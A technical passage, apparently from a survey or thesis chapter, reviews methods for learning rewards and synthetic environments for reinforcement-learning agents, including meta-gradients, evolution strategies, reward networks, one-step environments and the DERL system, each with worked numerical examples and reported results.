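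In the experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, the outer loop scored rewards by how well they predicted preferences between pairs of the agent's own attempts. The agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, yet the learned reward predicted preferences with only about 54% accuracy. A conventional method, which alternates between fitting the reward and training the agent, reached about 85%. A reward can apparently train an agent well while predicting preferences barely better than chance. Part of the gap may arise because two attempts by a good agent are harder to tell apart than two by a mediocre one.

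Another way round the Hessian is to train two copies of the agent. One copy maximises L, and the other maximises L plus a small multiple c of the success measure. The outer gradient is approximately

dF/dψ ≈ [∂L/∂ψ at the second copy − ∂L/∂ψ at the first copy] / c

In the example, ∂L/∂η is p. With c = 0.1, the copies have p = 0.525 and p = 0.5, so the estimate is 0.025/0.1 = 0.25, the same as before. Zeng and colleagues use a version of this method, as do Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*. A smaller c reduces the bias, but dividing by it magnifies any sampling noise. Gaur and colleagues evaluate both copies on the same trajectories, so most of the noise cancels before the division.

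### The meta-gradient

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, don't wait for an optimum. They differentiate through a single update of the agent, and so can improve the reward while the agent is still learning. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent plays an episode with its current parameters θ.
2. It takes one policy-gradient step on the task reward plus λ times the learned reward, which gives new parameters θ′.
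3. The outer loop estimates how the task return changes with θ′.
4. It multiplies this by the effect of ψ on θ′ and moves ψ in the resulting direction.

In symbols,

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_task+learned(θ)

dJ_task/dψ = dJ_task/dθ′ · dθ′/dψ

Here α is the step size and J is the expected return. Only the learned reward depends on ψ, so computing dθ′/dψ requires only the gradients of the reward network and the policy. Ideally, step 3 would use a new episode played with θ′. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reused the old episode and weighted each action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

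In the example, θ′ = η/4, so dθ′/dη = 0.25. The slope of success is also 0.25, so the meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. This is a quarter of the implicit gradient because one update takes the agent only part of the way to its optimum.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, showed that this one-step meta-gradient amounts to an alignment rule. It changes the learned reward so that the update the agent gets from it points in the same direction as the update it would get from the task reward. (Later work uses a similar alignment to choose training tasks for language models.)

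If the agent never succeeds at a task, the task reward gives no direction for the learned reward to align with, so the meta-gradient is zero. This applies to the previous section's strongest example in favour of a learned reward, a language model that fails all 16 attempts at a problem. A one-step meta-gradient can't find a helpful reward from that problem alone. The reward would have to be learned on problems that the model sometimes solves, and it might not carry over.

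Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on 15 Atari games. They added the learned reward to A2C, a standard policy-gradient agent, and compared it with plain A2C over 50 million steps, with five runs per game. The learned reward improved the human-normalised score on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them. It also did better than a fixed bonus for staying alive on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

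The comparison somewhat favoured the learned reward. For each game, the paper reports the learned reward's best result from up to 24 combinations of two extra settings, while plain A2C kept its default settings. The survival bonus had the same size in all 15 games, chosen by testing on two games.

A second test, on five simulated robots, had no such tuning for each task. The researchers withheld the task reward and delivered it every 20 steps, which makes it harder to tell which actions earned it. Over ten runs per robot, the learned reward clearly improved PPO, another policy-gradient method, on four robots and made it worse on the four-legged Ant. Agents trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as those trained on both rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah.

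The 2018 update works only if the inner agent learns by policy gradient. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a simplified learner in place of the real one when calculating the reward's effect, so its update works for any agent whose behaviour the outer loop can sample.

Meta-learning has since gone beyond adding a reward to A2C. DiscoRL learned the agent's whole update rule, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that this rule matched or beat rules designed by people on Atari and two other game benchmarks, Procgen and Crafter. DiscoRL shows that an outer loop can improve on what researchers have designed, although it learned a method for learning from rewards rather than a reward itself.

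### Short-horizon bias

An outer loop that evaluates rewards over only a few updates will favour those that help quickly, a problem called *short-horizon bias*. In Sorg's fish-and-worms example, when lifetimes were too short for the agent to benefit from fishing, the best reward penalised eating fish. An outer loop that evaluated rewards over such a short period would pick one that steers the agent away from the better food, and training for longer with the same reward would not correct this.

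*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), the classic analysis, studies learning rates, the sizes of the steps in training. It uses a simple model in which the loss is a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others, and the gradients are noisy. A small learning rate quickly reduces the error that noise causes in the steep directions, so it looks good one step ahead. But it also slows progress along the shallow directions, where most of the long-term gain lies. The bias disappears if there is no noise or the bowl is equally steep in every direction, because the learning rate that is best for the next step is then also best in the long run. Training a neural network usually involves both noise and uneven steepness.

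Differentiating through more of the training run helps only sometimes. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared short-horizon methods with differentiation through an entire, deliberately shortened training run. On small tabular datasets, the full horizon gave much better final results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the methods had similar final results. The paper speculates that the optimiser gets stuck in similar local optima on this dataset whatever the horizon.

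Differentiating through many updates is also difficult in practice, because the outer loop has to keep a record of all of them and the gradients tend to explode or vanish. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers therefore usually cut the calculation short and accept the resulting bias.

### Scoring whole training runs

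The outer loop can instead let each inner run finish and use only its score. This removes short-horizon bias if the runs are as long as the intended training, and the inner loop can use any algorithm. However, this method needs more training runs and is noisier.

An *evolution strategy* perturbs the reward's parameters at random, trains an agent on each version and moves the parameters towards the versions that scored well. If F(ψ) is the success of an agent trained on reward ψ, σ is the size of the perturbations and ε is a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, then

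∇_ψ E[ F(ψ + σε) ] = (1/σ) · E[ ε · F(ψ + σε) ]

The example uses one perturbation of +1 and one of −1. After one inner step, η = 1 gives success of 0.562 and η = −1 gives 0.438. The estimate is (0.562 − 0.438)/2 = 0.062, slightly below the meta-gradient's 0.0625 because the sigmoid flattens over that distance.

Noise is the bigger problem. If the outer loop tested each trained agent with a single attempt, which either succeeds or fails, it would need about 32 pairs of training runs to reduce the noise in the average gradient estimate to the size of the gradient. Perturbing η by only 0.1 would remove nearly all the bias, but would take about 3,200 pairs. Testing each agent many times also reduces this noise, and a test takes much less compute than a training run. The problem gets worse with more parameters, because each run returns one number however many parameters the outer loop has changed.

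A *proposer* is useful when the reward is a piece of code, which has no parameters to nudge. It is a model that writes candidate rewards, and policy gradient trains it as if writing a reward were an action. If it writes reward r with probability q_φ(r), where φ is its own parameters, then

∇_φ E[ F(r) ] = E[ F(r) · ∇_φ log q_φ(r) ]

Suppose the proposer chooses η = 1 with probability q = sigmoid(φ), where φ is its logit, and η = −1 otherwise. When the odds are equal, q = 0.5 and the gradient with respect to φ is q(1 − q) × (0.562 − 0.438) = 0.031. This is smaller than the other estimates because those are slopes with respect to η.

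A single sample gives a very poor estimate of this slope, either 0.281 or −0.219 depending on which reward the proposer writes. Subtracting the average success of 0.5 from each sample's success makes both estimates 0.031. GRPO subtracts a group's average for the same reason. DERL, a system for language-model agents, trains its proposer with policy gradient too.

| Method | Gradient in the example | Needed from the inner loop | Main weakness |
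|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation (τ = 1) | 0.25 for η | A finished run and second derivatives | Bias if the run stops early |
| Meta-gradient (one update) | 0.0625 for η | Derivatives of the update | Short-horizon bias |
| Evolution strategy (±1) | 0.062 for η | A score for each trained agent | Noise, especially with many parameters |
| Proposer (two rewards) | 0.031 for φ | A score for each trained agent | Noise, and it can only choose among rewards that it writes |

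Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, treat the reward function as an agent. Its action at each step is the reward it gives the inner agent, and ordinary PPO trains it to increase the inner agent's success. The tasks were robot-arm movements such as closing a door, and the inner agent trained for only 4,000 steps. Agents that learned from this reward succeeded more often than agents with a detailed hand-written one, even though the learned reward received only success signals at test time. The learned reward had an advantage, though, because the outer loop had already used the detailed rewards on 50 variations of the same movement. Pappalardo and colleagues also say that a meta-gradient may be less noisy, since it uses knowledge of how the reward affects the agent.

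*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) shows how to get an unbiased gradient for a whole inner run without differentiating through it. The method replaces every reward in the run with a coin flip that has the same average. If rewards lie between −R and R, a reward of r becomes +2R with probability 1/2 + r/(4R) and −2R otherwise. The reward's parameters then affect training only by changing the probabilities of the flips. Those probabilities are known exactly, so the outer loop can apply the proposer's formula to the flips. In the example, with R = 1, one flip gives a gradient of 0.061. A real run has a flip for every sampled reward, and each flip adds noise.

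### Search by a language model

A language model can also improve a reward without a gradient. The outer loop gives the model earlier candidates and their scores and prompts it for a better one. The loop then trains an agent with the new candidate and adds the result to the prompt. This typically takes tens of candidates, while an evolutionary search over programs can take thousands.

Goldie and colleagues compared this approach with evolution strategies, meta-gradients and several ways of compressing a learned algorithm into a smaller network or a formula. The outer loop learned either an optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, or part of the agent's loss function, but not a reward. The researchers trained it on a simulated robot or a set of four small arcade games, then also tested the result on other tasks.

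The language model did best when what it had to learn had few inputs and a good starting point existed. For a simple optimiser, it beat evolution strategies by a wide margin on both the training tasks and new ones. For the loss function, it started from PPO and did worse than the other methods on the training tasks but generalised best to new ones, probably because its proposals stayed close to PPO. The language model failed badly when the optimiser had 20 inputs, and many of its proposals crashed. Evolution strategies could handle those inputs but needed far more training runs.

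If the same pattern holds for rewards, a language model is a sensible choice for a short reward program with a few readable terms, and gradients or evolution are better for a neural reward that takes in raw text or images. The evidence is thin, because Goldie and colleagues ran each outer loop only once, due to the cost. They also used o3-mini, a language model from early 2025, and current models would probably write code that crashes less often. The study didn't compare meta-gradients with evolution on the same problem, though it cites earlier work in which evolution often found better algorithms.

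### Convergence guarantees

Several recent theorems give the number of samples that two-level reinforcement learning needs to reduce the expected squared size of the outer gradient to about ε. The counts below leave out logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 4 for a rate of ε⁻², by 8 for ε⁻³ and by 1,024 for ε⁻¹⁰.

*On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reached a sample complexity of ε⁻³ for tasks with continuous states and actions. In July 2026, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal reduced this to ε⁻² in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*. They extended the entropy-bonus method of Yang and colleagues to policies that can't represent the ideal solution exactly, and their gradient has an error that depends on how far the policy falls short of that solution. Gaur and colleagues matched the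 rate in November, while updating the reward, the agent and its value estimates together instead of finishing an inner run for each reward update. Saxena and Aggarwal's coin-flip method has a sample complexity of ε⁻⁸ if the inner and outer loops need the same accuracy, but it also handles safety constraints on the agent. The rates apply to different problems, so they don't give a straightforward ranking of the methods.

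Earlier proofs often relied on a demanding assumption, the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires the gradient to be large whenever the objective is far from its optimum. This rules out flat places where learning stalls. Gaur and colleagues constructed a smooth policy that has such a flat place even with exact value estimates, so the condition can fail in ordinary-looking cases.

Their own theorem replaces it with a long list of other conditions:

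- The number of actions is finite, and the agent can restart from its initial states at will.
- The reward and the outer loss are bounded and smooth.
- The policy is a particular kind of neural network, and a strong enough KL penalty keeps it near its starting point.
- The value estimates use fixed features that can represent the true values exactly.

The KL penalty resembles the one in language-model training, but the rest of the setup differs. For example, GRPO has no value estimates. A strong penalty also limits the theorem to agents that stay fairly close to their starting policy.

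Regularisation can also change the solution. In the example with τ = 1, if the learned reward can't exceed 1, the best trained agent succeeds only 73% of the time. Without the entropy bonus, any positive reward would eventually raise the success rate to 100%. Zeng and colleagues therefore shrink the bonus to zero during training. Their guarantee for the original problem, without the bonus, scales as ε⁻¹⁰, compared with ε⁻³ if the bonus stays fixed. It assumes finite states and actions and an initial distribution that covers every state. Their method also did better than comparable methods at training a small language model to write happy tweets.

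These theorems guarantee only a small outer gradient, which can occur with a good reward or a useless one. When agents trained on a reward almost never succeed, the gradient is also close to zero, because small changes to the reward make no difference. So the theorems support the claim that the outer loop will settle down, but not that it will find a reward better than the success measure.

### Predicting the result of an inner run

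For language models, even a few thousand complete inner runs may be too expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues wanted to train a proposer to suggest better ways of training small language models, such as changes to the architecture, the optimiser or the training objective. One run of a 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 GPU-hours, so training the proposer with 100 updates, or 25,600 proposals, would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

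A second language model, GPT-6-sol, predicted how much each proposal would reduce the small model's error, and its predictions served as the proposer's reward. The predictor had the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. At three points during training, the proposals it currently rated highest were run and the real results were added to its prompt. The procedure took 200 real runs and cost about $56,000, including training the proposer.

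Before training, the proposals from the proposer, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, made results worse on average. After training, they reduced error on held-out tasks by an average of 0.017 bits per byte for ordinary language models, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6-sol's own proposals. The trained proposer also did better on diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. However, about four fifths of the gains on ordinary models came from one family, Qwen3, which made up a fifth of the tests. On another family, NanoChat, the trained proposer's changes made results slightly worse on average, and GPT-6-sol with 300 experimental records in its prompt beat it every time.

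The real runs were essential for keeping the predictor accurate. In a comparison without the three updates, the predictor at first put 72% of pairs of proposals in the right order. As the proposer learned which proposals the predictor scored highly, this fell to 37%, worse than guessing. For example, the predictor predicted that one change to NanoChat's optimiser would bring a clear improvement, but the change was clearly harmful. During training, this change rose from 30% to 79% of the proposals for NanoChat. With the real result in the predictor's prompt, its share fell to 8%.

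The choice of which proposals to check with real runs also mattered. When Lin and colleagues checked randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, with the same number of runs, the average improvement fell from 0.017 to 0.011. The predictor's mistakes do the most damage among the highest-rated proposals, because training reinforces those. Even with the updates, the predictor ordered only 61% to 69% of pairs correctly, but this was enough to train a useful proposer.

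## Reward networks and synthetic environments learned by evolution

Lin and colleagues predicted the results of most of their inner runs because training language models takes so much compute. CartPole agents train in a minute or two on one processor core, so Ferreira and colleagues could run every candidate in full. Their 2022 experiments, the basis for the 2025 proposal, cover five small control tasks.

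The idea came from Generative Teaching Networks, which Such and colleagues introduced in 2020. These networks learn to produce artificial training examples for supervised learning, and their score is how well another network performs after training on the examples. Ferreira and colleagues applied the idea to sequential decision tasks and replaced meta-gradients with an evolution strategy.

### The algorithm

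The synthetic environment for CartPole is a neural network with a single hidden layer of 83 units. Starting from parameters ψ, the outer loop repeats four steps:

1. It draws random noise εᵢ for each of 16 candidates and adds it to the parameters, so that ψᵢ = ψ + εᵢ.
2. It trains a new, randomly initialised agent in each candidate environment for up to 1,000 episodes.
3. It freezes each agent and runs it on the real task for 10 episodes. The average total reward is the candidate's score Fᵢ.
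4. It moves ψ towards the noise that produced better agents:

ψ ← ψ + (α / 16σ) · Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

Here α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. One search runs for 200 rounds, which took five to six hours for CartPole on 16 cores.

The outer loop converts these scores into weights. It gives zero weight to candidates that do no better than the current environment and weights the others in proportion to their improvement. For example, if the current environment's agent scores 100 and three candidates score 90, 120 and 180, their weights are 0, 0.2 and 0.8.

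Step 2 needs a stopping rule because a high synthetic reward doesn't necessarily mean the agent is good at the real task. The run ends when the average rewards over the last 10 and last 20 episodes differ by at most 1%.

Before the main experiments, an automatic tuner chose many of the settings for the agents and the evolution strategy. According to the paper, success depends heavily on this tuning. For synthetic environments, settings that worked on one task usually didn't work on another.

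### Results on CartPole and Acrobot

For the main test, the researchers ran 40 separate searches and trained 10 new agents in each of the resulting environments. They then ran each agent on the real task for 10 episodes, for a total of 4,000 episodes. The agents used DDQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. Their learning rates, batch sizes and layer widths varied at random over ninefold ranges.

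On CartPole, these agents had a mean score of 190.7 out of 200, slightly below the 195 that counts as solving the task. They trained for 6,818 steps on average, compared with 16,887 for agents that learned on the real task.

The step counts aren't quite comparable. Agents on the real task stopped training once their test scores passed 195, while agents in the synthetic environments stopped when their synthetic reward levelled off, whether or not they could balance the pole.

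The results were much worse when the search had used the same agent settings in every inner run. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to the environment overfitting to one particular learner. When they drew new settings at random before each inner run, the environments worked for a wide range of agents. The test used the same ranges as the search, so it didn't cover agents with settings outside them.

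The environments also worked for Dueling DDQN, a closely related learner with a different network design. It needed 6,781 steps on them, compared with 12,745 on the real task. Transfer to TD3, an actor-critic method, was weak.

Some individual environments did train TD3 well. The researchers tested all 40 and selected five that gave high scores. TD3 agents trained in these five averaged 187 after 6,287 steps, compared with 152 after 17,874 steps for agents trained on the real task. However, a new search might not find such an environment, and identifying the good ones takes further tests on the real task. *Learning Synthetic Environments for Reinforcement Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Ferreira, Nierhoff and Hutter, 2021), the first version of this work, had suggested varying the type of learner during the search.

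In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part arm and loses a point for each step, and a score of −100 counts as solved. Dueling DDQN trained for 18,376 steps in the synthetic environments, compared with 29,531 on the real task. It averaged −111, better than the agents trained on the real task. With the five best environments for TD3, training took 14,408 steps instead of 80,837, but many TD3 runs failed and the mean score was −343. A run that levels off at a bad policy also stops early, so a short run isn't necessarily a good sign.

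### Environments that teach without being accurate

Ferreira and colleagues compared the states and rewards that agents met during synthetic training with those they later met on the real task. Some state variables covered a narrower range in the synthetic environment than in the real one, while others covered a wider range, including pole angles beyond the real limits. Real CartPole gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the synthetic rewards varied.

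In testing, agents encountered states and rewards they had rarely seen in training. But ten agents trained in one randomly chosen environment still averaged 199.3 on CartPole, and ten trained in another averaged −91.6 on Acrobot.

The researchers also fed the states and actions from the real tests into the synthetic environment. Its responses were closer to those from synthetic training than to those from the real environment, so the environment probably caused most of the difference, not the agents' behaviour. They attribute the difference to the synthetic environment guiding agents towards the states that matter most for the task. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

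They also trained networks of the same design to predict the real task accurately, using all the real data from the searches. Agents that learned in these models averaged only 15 on CartPole, where random actions score about 21, even though the models' average error was 5 × 10⁻⁷. An accurate model that produces agents worse than random probably has some specific fault. The paper suggests several, including overfitting, but tests none of them, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems for choosing an environment by its effect on agents.

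### World models

A *world model* is a simulator trained to predict the real environment. *Learning from less*, a typical example, fits simple equations to two standard control tasks, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, using 75 and 1,000 data points respectively. The simulated states correlate with the real ones at more than 0.997, and computation falls by 20–35%.

In *One-shot World Models Using a Transformer Trained on a Synthetic Prior*, Ferreira, Schlageter and colleagues (2024) tried to build a world model that needs no training on the target task. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned by predicting the behaviour of thousands of made-up environments, which consisted of random, untrained neural networks and simple physics of motion. Ferreira's dissertation reprints the paper as a chapter.

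To simulate a real task, the transformer receives 1,000 steps of random play as context and predicts what happens next, with its parameters fixed. An agent then trains on these predictions. No outer loop adjusts the transformer according to how well agents do.

Agents trained this way scored 196.5 on CartPole, compared with 200 for agents that learned on the real task, and solved a small grid world. On MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, they scored −200, the same as random actions. They were barely better than random at swinging up a pendulum.

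These scores depended on testing each agent on the real task after every 100 training steps and keeping the best version. The tests used far more real experience than the 1,000 steps of context. Without this selection, some CartPole agents got much worse later in training. The paper suggests that they had learned to rely on the model's errors, such as its failure to capture a slow drift of the pole.

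The CartPole result shows that agents can learn the task from a model trained for prediction, contrary to what the 2022 comparison might suggest. Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence for judging a model by the agents trained in it. The researchers tried five ways of collecting the 1,000 steps of context and, for each task, picked the one with the lowest prediction error. On CartPole, mixing expert and random actions reduced the error from 0.0048 to 0.00079, but the agents' average score fell from 196.5 to 108. On a simpler task, moving a point along a line, lower error coincided with better agents.

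Each result came from only three training runs, and the error measure counted expert and random play equally, which may not match the states that matter when an agent is learning. But if accuracy on one set of states can be this misleading on CartPole, it makes sense to check the trained agent as well.

### Curricula and adversarial environments

A *curriculum* is a series of training tasks, chosen or generated, that often runs from easy to hard. *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience* (2024) measures how much training on each of three mazes helps an agent solve a target maze. When the target was the two-room maze, only training on that maze helped. For the four-room maze, training on the two-room maze helped too, and for the six-room maze, training on the four-room maze helped as much as training on the target itself.

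The three mazes in that study are fixed, and the problem is choosing which to use. A synthetic environment doesn't have to be easier than the task, or even recognisable as a version of it. Ferreira and colleagues also look for a single environment that contains everything the agent needs, whereas a curriculum would use several.

In *adversarial environment design*, a generator searches for environments that expose an agent's weaknesses. A 2020 method by Dennis and colleagues trains two agents and favours environments in which one does much better than the other. Adversarial design usually aims to produce an agent that copes with many situations, whereas a synthetic environment is meant to make the agent good at one given task. *Domain randomisation* also aims to prepare an agent for many situations, but it varies the environment at random, regardless of the agent's performance.

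### Four kinds of reward network

Learning state changes as well as rewards is hard, so Ferreira and colleagues also tried reward networks. They tested four formulas for the reward that the agent gets for moving from state s to state s′, in which r is the real reward and Φ is the learned function:

| Variant | Reward for the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive potential | r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | A good default, but often no better than the baselines |
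| Exclusive potential | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | More likely to fail |
| Additive non-potential | r + Φ(s′) | Never failed completely, and often beat additive potential |
| Exclusive non-potential | Φ(s′) | Useful rewards near the start and goal of Cliff Walking, but poor guidance between them |

The shaping theorem's guarantee applies only to the additive potential variant. The theorem also requires Φ to be zero in final states, which the formula alone doesn't ensure.

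The search used 50 rounds of 16 candidates and tested each agent for only one episode. It also had a different success measure. Synthetic environments made training faster although their score counted only the agent's real reward, but reward networks needed a direct incentive for speed. The outer loop therefore minimised

n + 100 · max(0, C_solved − C_final)

where n is the number of training steps, C_solved is the score that counts as solving the task and C_final is the agent's score at the end of training. A CartPole agent that finished at 190 instead of 195 would incur a penalty equal to 500 extra training steps.

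The researchers tested the networks on four tasks: Cliff Walking, in which the agent crosses a grid without stepping off a cliff; CartPole; a version of MountainCar with continuous control; and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The baselines were an agent with the ordinary reward and one with a curiosity bonus, which is larger when the agent poorly predicts the effects of its actions. For Cliff Walking, the researchers added a bonus for rarely tried actions.

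On every task, at least one variant learned much faster than the baselines. However, picking the best of four variants after seeing the results makes the method look somewhat better than it would in practice. The reward networks also had a head start because they had already learned from many agents on the same task, while the baselines started from scratch.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the additive non-potential variant did well because it resembles potential-based shaping without discounting. But even when γ = 1, the variant lacks the −Φ(s) term that cancels the reward for going back and forth. In the five-cell corridor from earlier, with Φ(s) = s/4 and a limit of 20 steps, an agent trained with this variant would earn 3.25 by going directly to the goal and 13.25 by moving between cells 2 and 3 before reaching the goal on step 19.

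Subtracting 1 from Φ in every cell solves this problem. Each step before the goal then lowers the total, so the direct route is best again, with a total of 0.25. The same change would have no effect in undiscounted potential-based shaping. The non-potential variant can therefore work well, but only if the outer loop finds a suitable level for Φ.

The learned rewards for Cliff Walking show how the two additive variants sped up training. The potential version rewarded moves towards the row next to the cliff and discouraged moves away from it, which left the agent less of the grid to explore. The non-potential version gave high rewards along the shortest safe path to the goal.

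On HalfCheetah, the additive non-potential agents learned fastest but levelled off at a score of about 3,000. C_solved was set to that score, so the outer loop did not favour rewards that produced better runners. The researchers think this probably caused the plateau. Training the fastest possible runner would require a different success measure.

Reward networks were less prone to overfitting than synthetic environments. Varying the agents' settings during the search made no difference, and the rewards also worked for learning algorithms not used in the search. For example, networks developed with TD3 sped up PPO moderately on MountainCar and gave it a higher final score on HalfCheetah. But on Cliff Walking and CartPole, some variants taught the new algorithm a good policy and then made it worse. The paper does not identify the cause, but suggests stopping training early.

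### Environments with only one step

Reward networks scaled to HalfCheetah without much trouble, but in preliminary tests, 16 candidates per round weren't enough to learn a synthetic environment for either HalfCheetah or Humanoid, a simulated person. Liesen, Lu and colleagues (2024) had much more success with a simpler kind of environment in *Discovering Minimal Reinforcement Learning Environments*.

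They began by learning the starting states too, which Ferreira and colleagues had taken from the real task. In most of the resulting environments, more than 80% of episodes ended after one step, so they fixed the episode length at one step. In this setup, called a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees a state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the episode ends.

Liesen and colleagues proved that for any task, even one like walking, a suitable training environment exists in which each episode lasts one step. In their construction, the reward for each state and action is the best return available in the real task after that action, and episodes start in states that an optimal agent visits. An agent that maximises its immediate reward in each of these states will choose the same actions as an optimal agent on the real task.

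In the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.99, moving right from cell 1 is worth 0.98 and moving left is worth 0.96. The one-step environment would place the agent in cell 1 and give it these values as rewards. The agent wouldn't need to plan, because the values already account for later rewards.

However, calculating these values requires the solution. The theorem doesn't show how to find the environment without the solution, or how quickly an agent would learn in that environment. A gap as small as the one between 0.98 and 0.96 may also be hard to learn from. When Liesen and colleagues used an expert's estimated values as rewards for the pendulum task, agents learned poorly, and the researchers suspect that small gaps between the values were the reason.

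On the pendulum, rewarding the agent for choosing actions close to the expert's worked about as well as the learned reward, and so did having the agent copy the expert's policy directly. This suggests that the learned reward contains much the same information as an expert's solution.

Both alternatives worked within 10,000 steps only with the learned starting states, which covered much more of the pendulum's state space than the expert does. This does not fit well with the 2022 explanation that synthetic environments work by steering agents towards the relevant states. Broad coverage may matter as much as steering, at least when episodes last one step.

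Learning the starting states also made the search succeed on MountainCar. In the original design, the agent had to reach important states through a chain of learned transitions, and every search on this task failed, even with a larger population. Learned starting states can put the agent in those states immediately. PPO then learned MountainCar reliably, which it doesn't do when trained on the real task, even with tuned settings.

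Liesen and colleagues made three other changes to reach harder tasks:

- They used up to 256 candidates per round instead of 16, and up to 2,000 rounds instead of 200.
- The inner loop used several learning algorithms, including PPO and TD3, so the environment couldn't specialise in one of them.
- For the simulated robots, tests on the real task grew from 100 to 1,000 steps during the search. With full-length tests from the start, the search got stuck on environments that taught robots to balance without moving forward.

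The table gives the best average score among the four learning algorithms on each robot task. Agents trained for 10,000 steps in the one-step environment or about 5 million steps on the real task.

| Task | One-step environment | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,012 | 3,326 |
| Walker2D | 1,323 | 4,606 |
| Swimmer | 365 | 349 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,556 | 13,214 |
| Humanoid Standup | 21,105 | 28,376 |

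This is a big advance on CartPole, but the agents reached only about half the best score on HalfCheetah and less than a third on Walker2D. Some learners also benefited less than others. For example, PPO scored 1,657 on HalfCheetah after training in the one-step environment, even though the search had included it.

### Learning a few examples

*Behaviour Distillation* (Lupu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the training environment with a small set of states, each paired with an action. The outer loop evolves these pairs, and the inner loop trains a network to copy them. For CartPole, two pairs are enough to teach the agent to push left when the pole leans left and right when it leans right.

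In at least six of eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained by 64 pairs per task did about as well as directly evolved networks, or better. PPO still did better overall. As with synthetic environments, the pairs could overfit to the learner. Starting every inner run from the same initial weights, rather than random ones, raised the agents' scores but made the pairs less useful for training new networks.

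On Humanoid Standup, the search found a fault in the simulator's collision physics that let the agent launch itself into the air and get an extremely high score. The agents only copied examples, so no learned reward caused this. The success measure was flawed, and the outer loop selected the examples that exploited it.

### The cost of learning an environment

Learning one synthetic environment takes more real experience than training one agent on the real task, as Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge. If every CartPole test lasted the full 200 steps, testing 16 candidates for 10 episodes each over 50 rounds would use 1.6 million real steps, as many as training about 95 agents directly. Weak agents drop the pole early, which lowers the total, but the initial tuning adds to it. The method saves real experience only if someone trains many agents on the same task.

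The one-step environments take much more computation to learn. For a simulated robot, learning one required 512,000 inner runs (2,000 rounds of 256 candidates), and one search took up to 24 hours on modern GPUs. Liesen and colleagues say this is far more computation than training an agent directly.

They also demonstrate a use that could justify the computation spent learning a synthetic environment. Developing a new learning algorithm means training many agents on the same task, so they used the one-step pendulum environment to learn a replacement for part of PPO. This took about a hundredth of the environment steps needed with the real pendulum. The resulting algorithm learned the pendulum task faster than PPO and did about as well as PPO on Hopper, which wasn't used to develop it.

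For HalfCheetah, learning a reward network took 50 rounds of 16 candidates and about 28 hours on 16 CPU cores. This search was far smaller than the search for a one-step environment because the real simulator supplied the state changes. The result supports Ferreira's proposal to learn a reward for language models instead of a complete synthetic environment, provided that running the real task is practical.

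Some methods learn more than the reward but less than the whole environment. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) keeps the real simulator but searches for both the reward and the information that the agent receives about each state. A language model writes the candidates for an evolutionary search. This extends automated reward design to tasks where nobody has yet decided what the agent should observe.

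## Learned rewards for language-model agents

Reward networks sped up the training of small control agents. Premise 3 is that the method also works for language-model agents. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test so far in *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. A revision in October 2026 renamed the method Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning and kept the abbreviation, DERL.

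### How DERL builds a reward

DERL's outer loop trains a proposer, a small language model that writes the reward as a short formula. The formula combines *primitives*, which are programs that each score one aspect of an attempt. People write the primitives in advance. For tasks in which an agent takes many actions, there are four:

- g₁ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't.
- g₂ is the average step score over the first third of the attempt.
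- g₃ is the average step score over the middle third.
- g₄ is the average step score over the last third.

The step scores follow RLVMR, a 2025 system with hand-designed rewards. The agent labels each action as exploration, planning or formatting, and a simple rule checks whether the action matches its label.

One formula that the proposer wrote is

g₁ + g₂ · (g₃/2) − g₄/3

An agent that completes the task with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 receives a reward of 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.25. If it failed the task with the same step scores, it would receive 0.25.

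The search starts by splitting the training tasks at random, with 80% for the inner loop and 20% for validation. Each round then has four steps:

1. The proposer, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, writes eight formulas. A filter on its output allows only the names of primitives, numbers, arithmetic operators and brackets.
2. For each formula, a separate copy of the agent trains with GRPO on the 80%.
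3. Each trained agent attempts the validation tasks, and its success rate becomes the formula's score. A formula that doesn't run scores 0.
4. GRPO updates the proposer, so that formulas with above-average scores become more likely.

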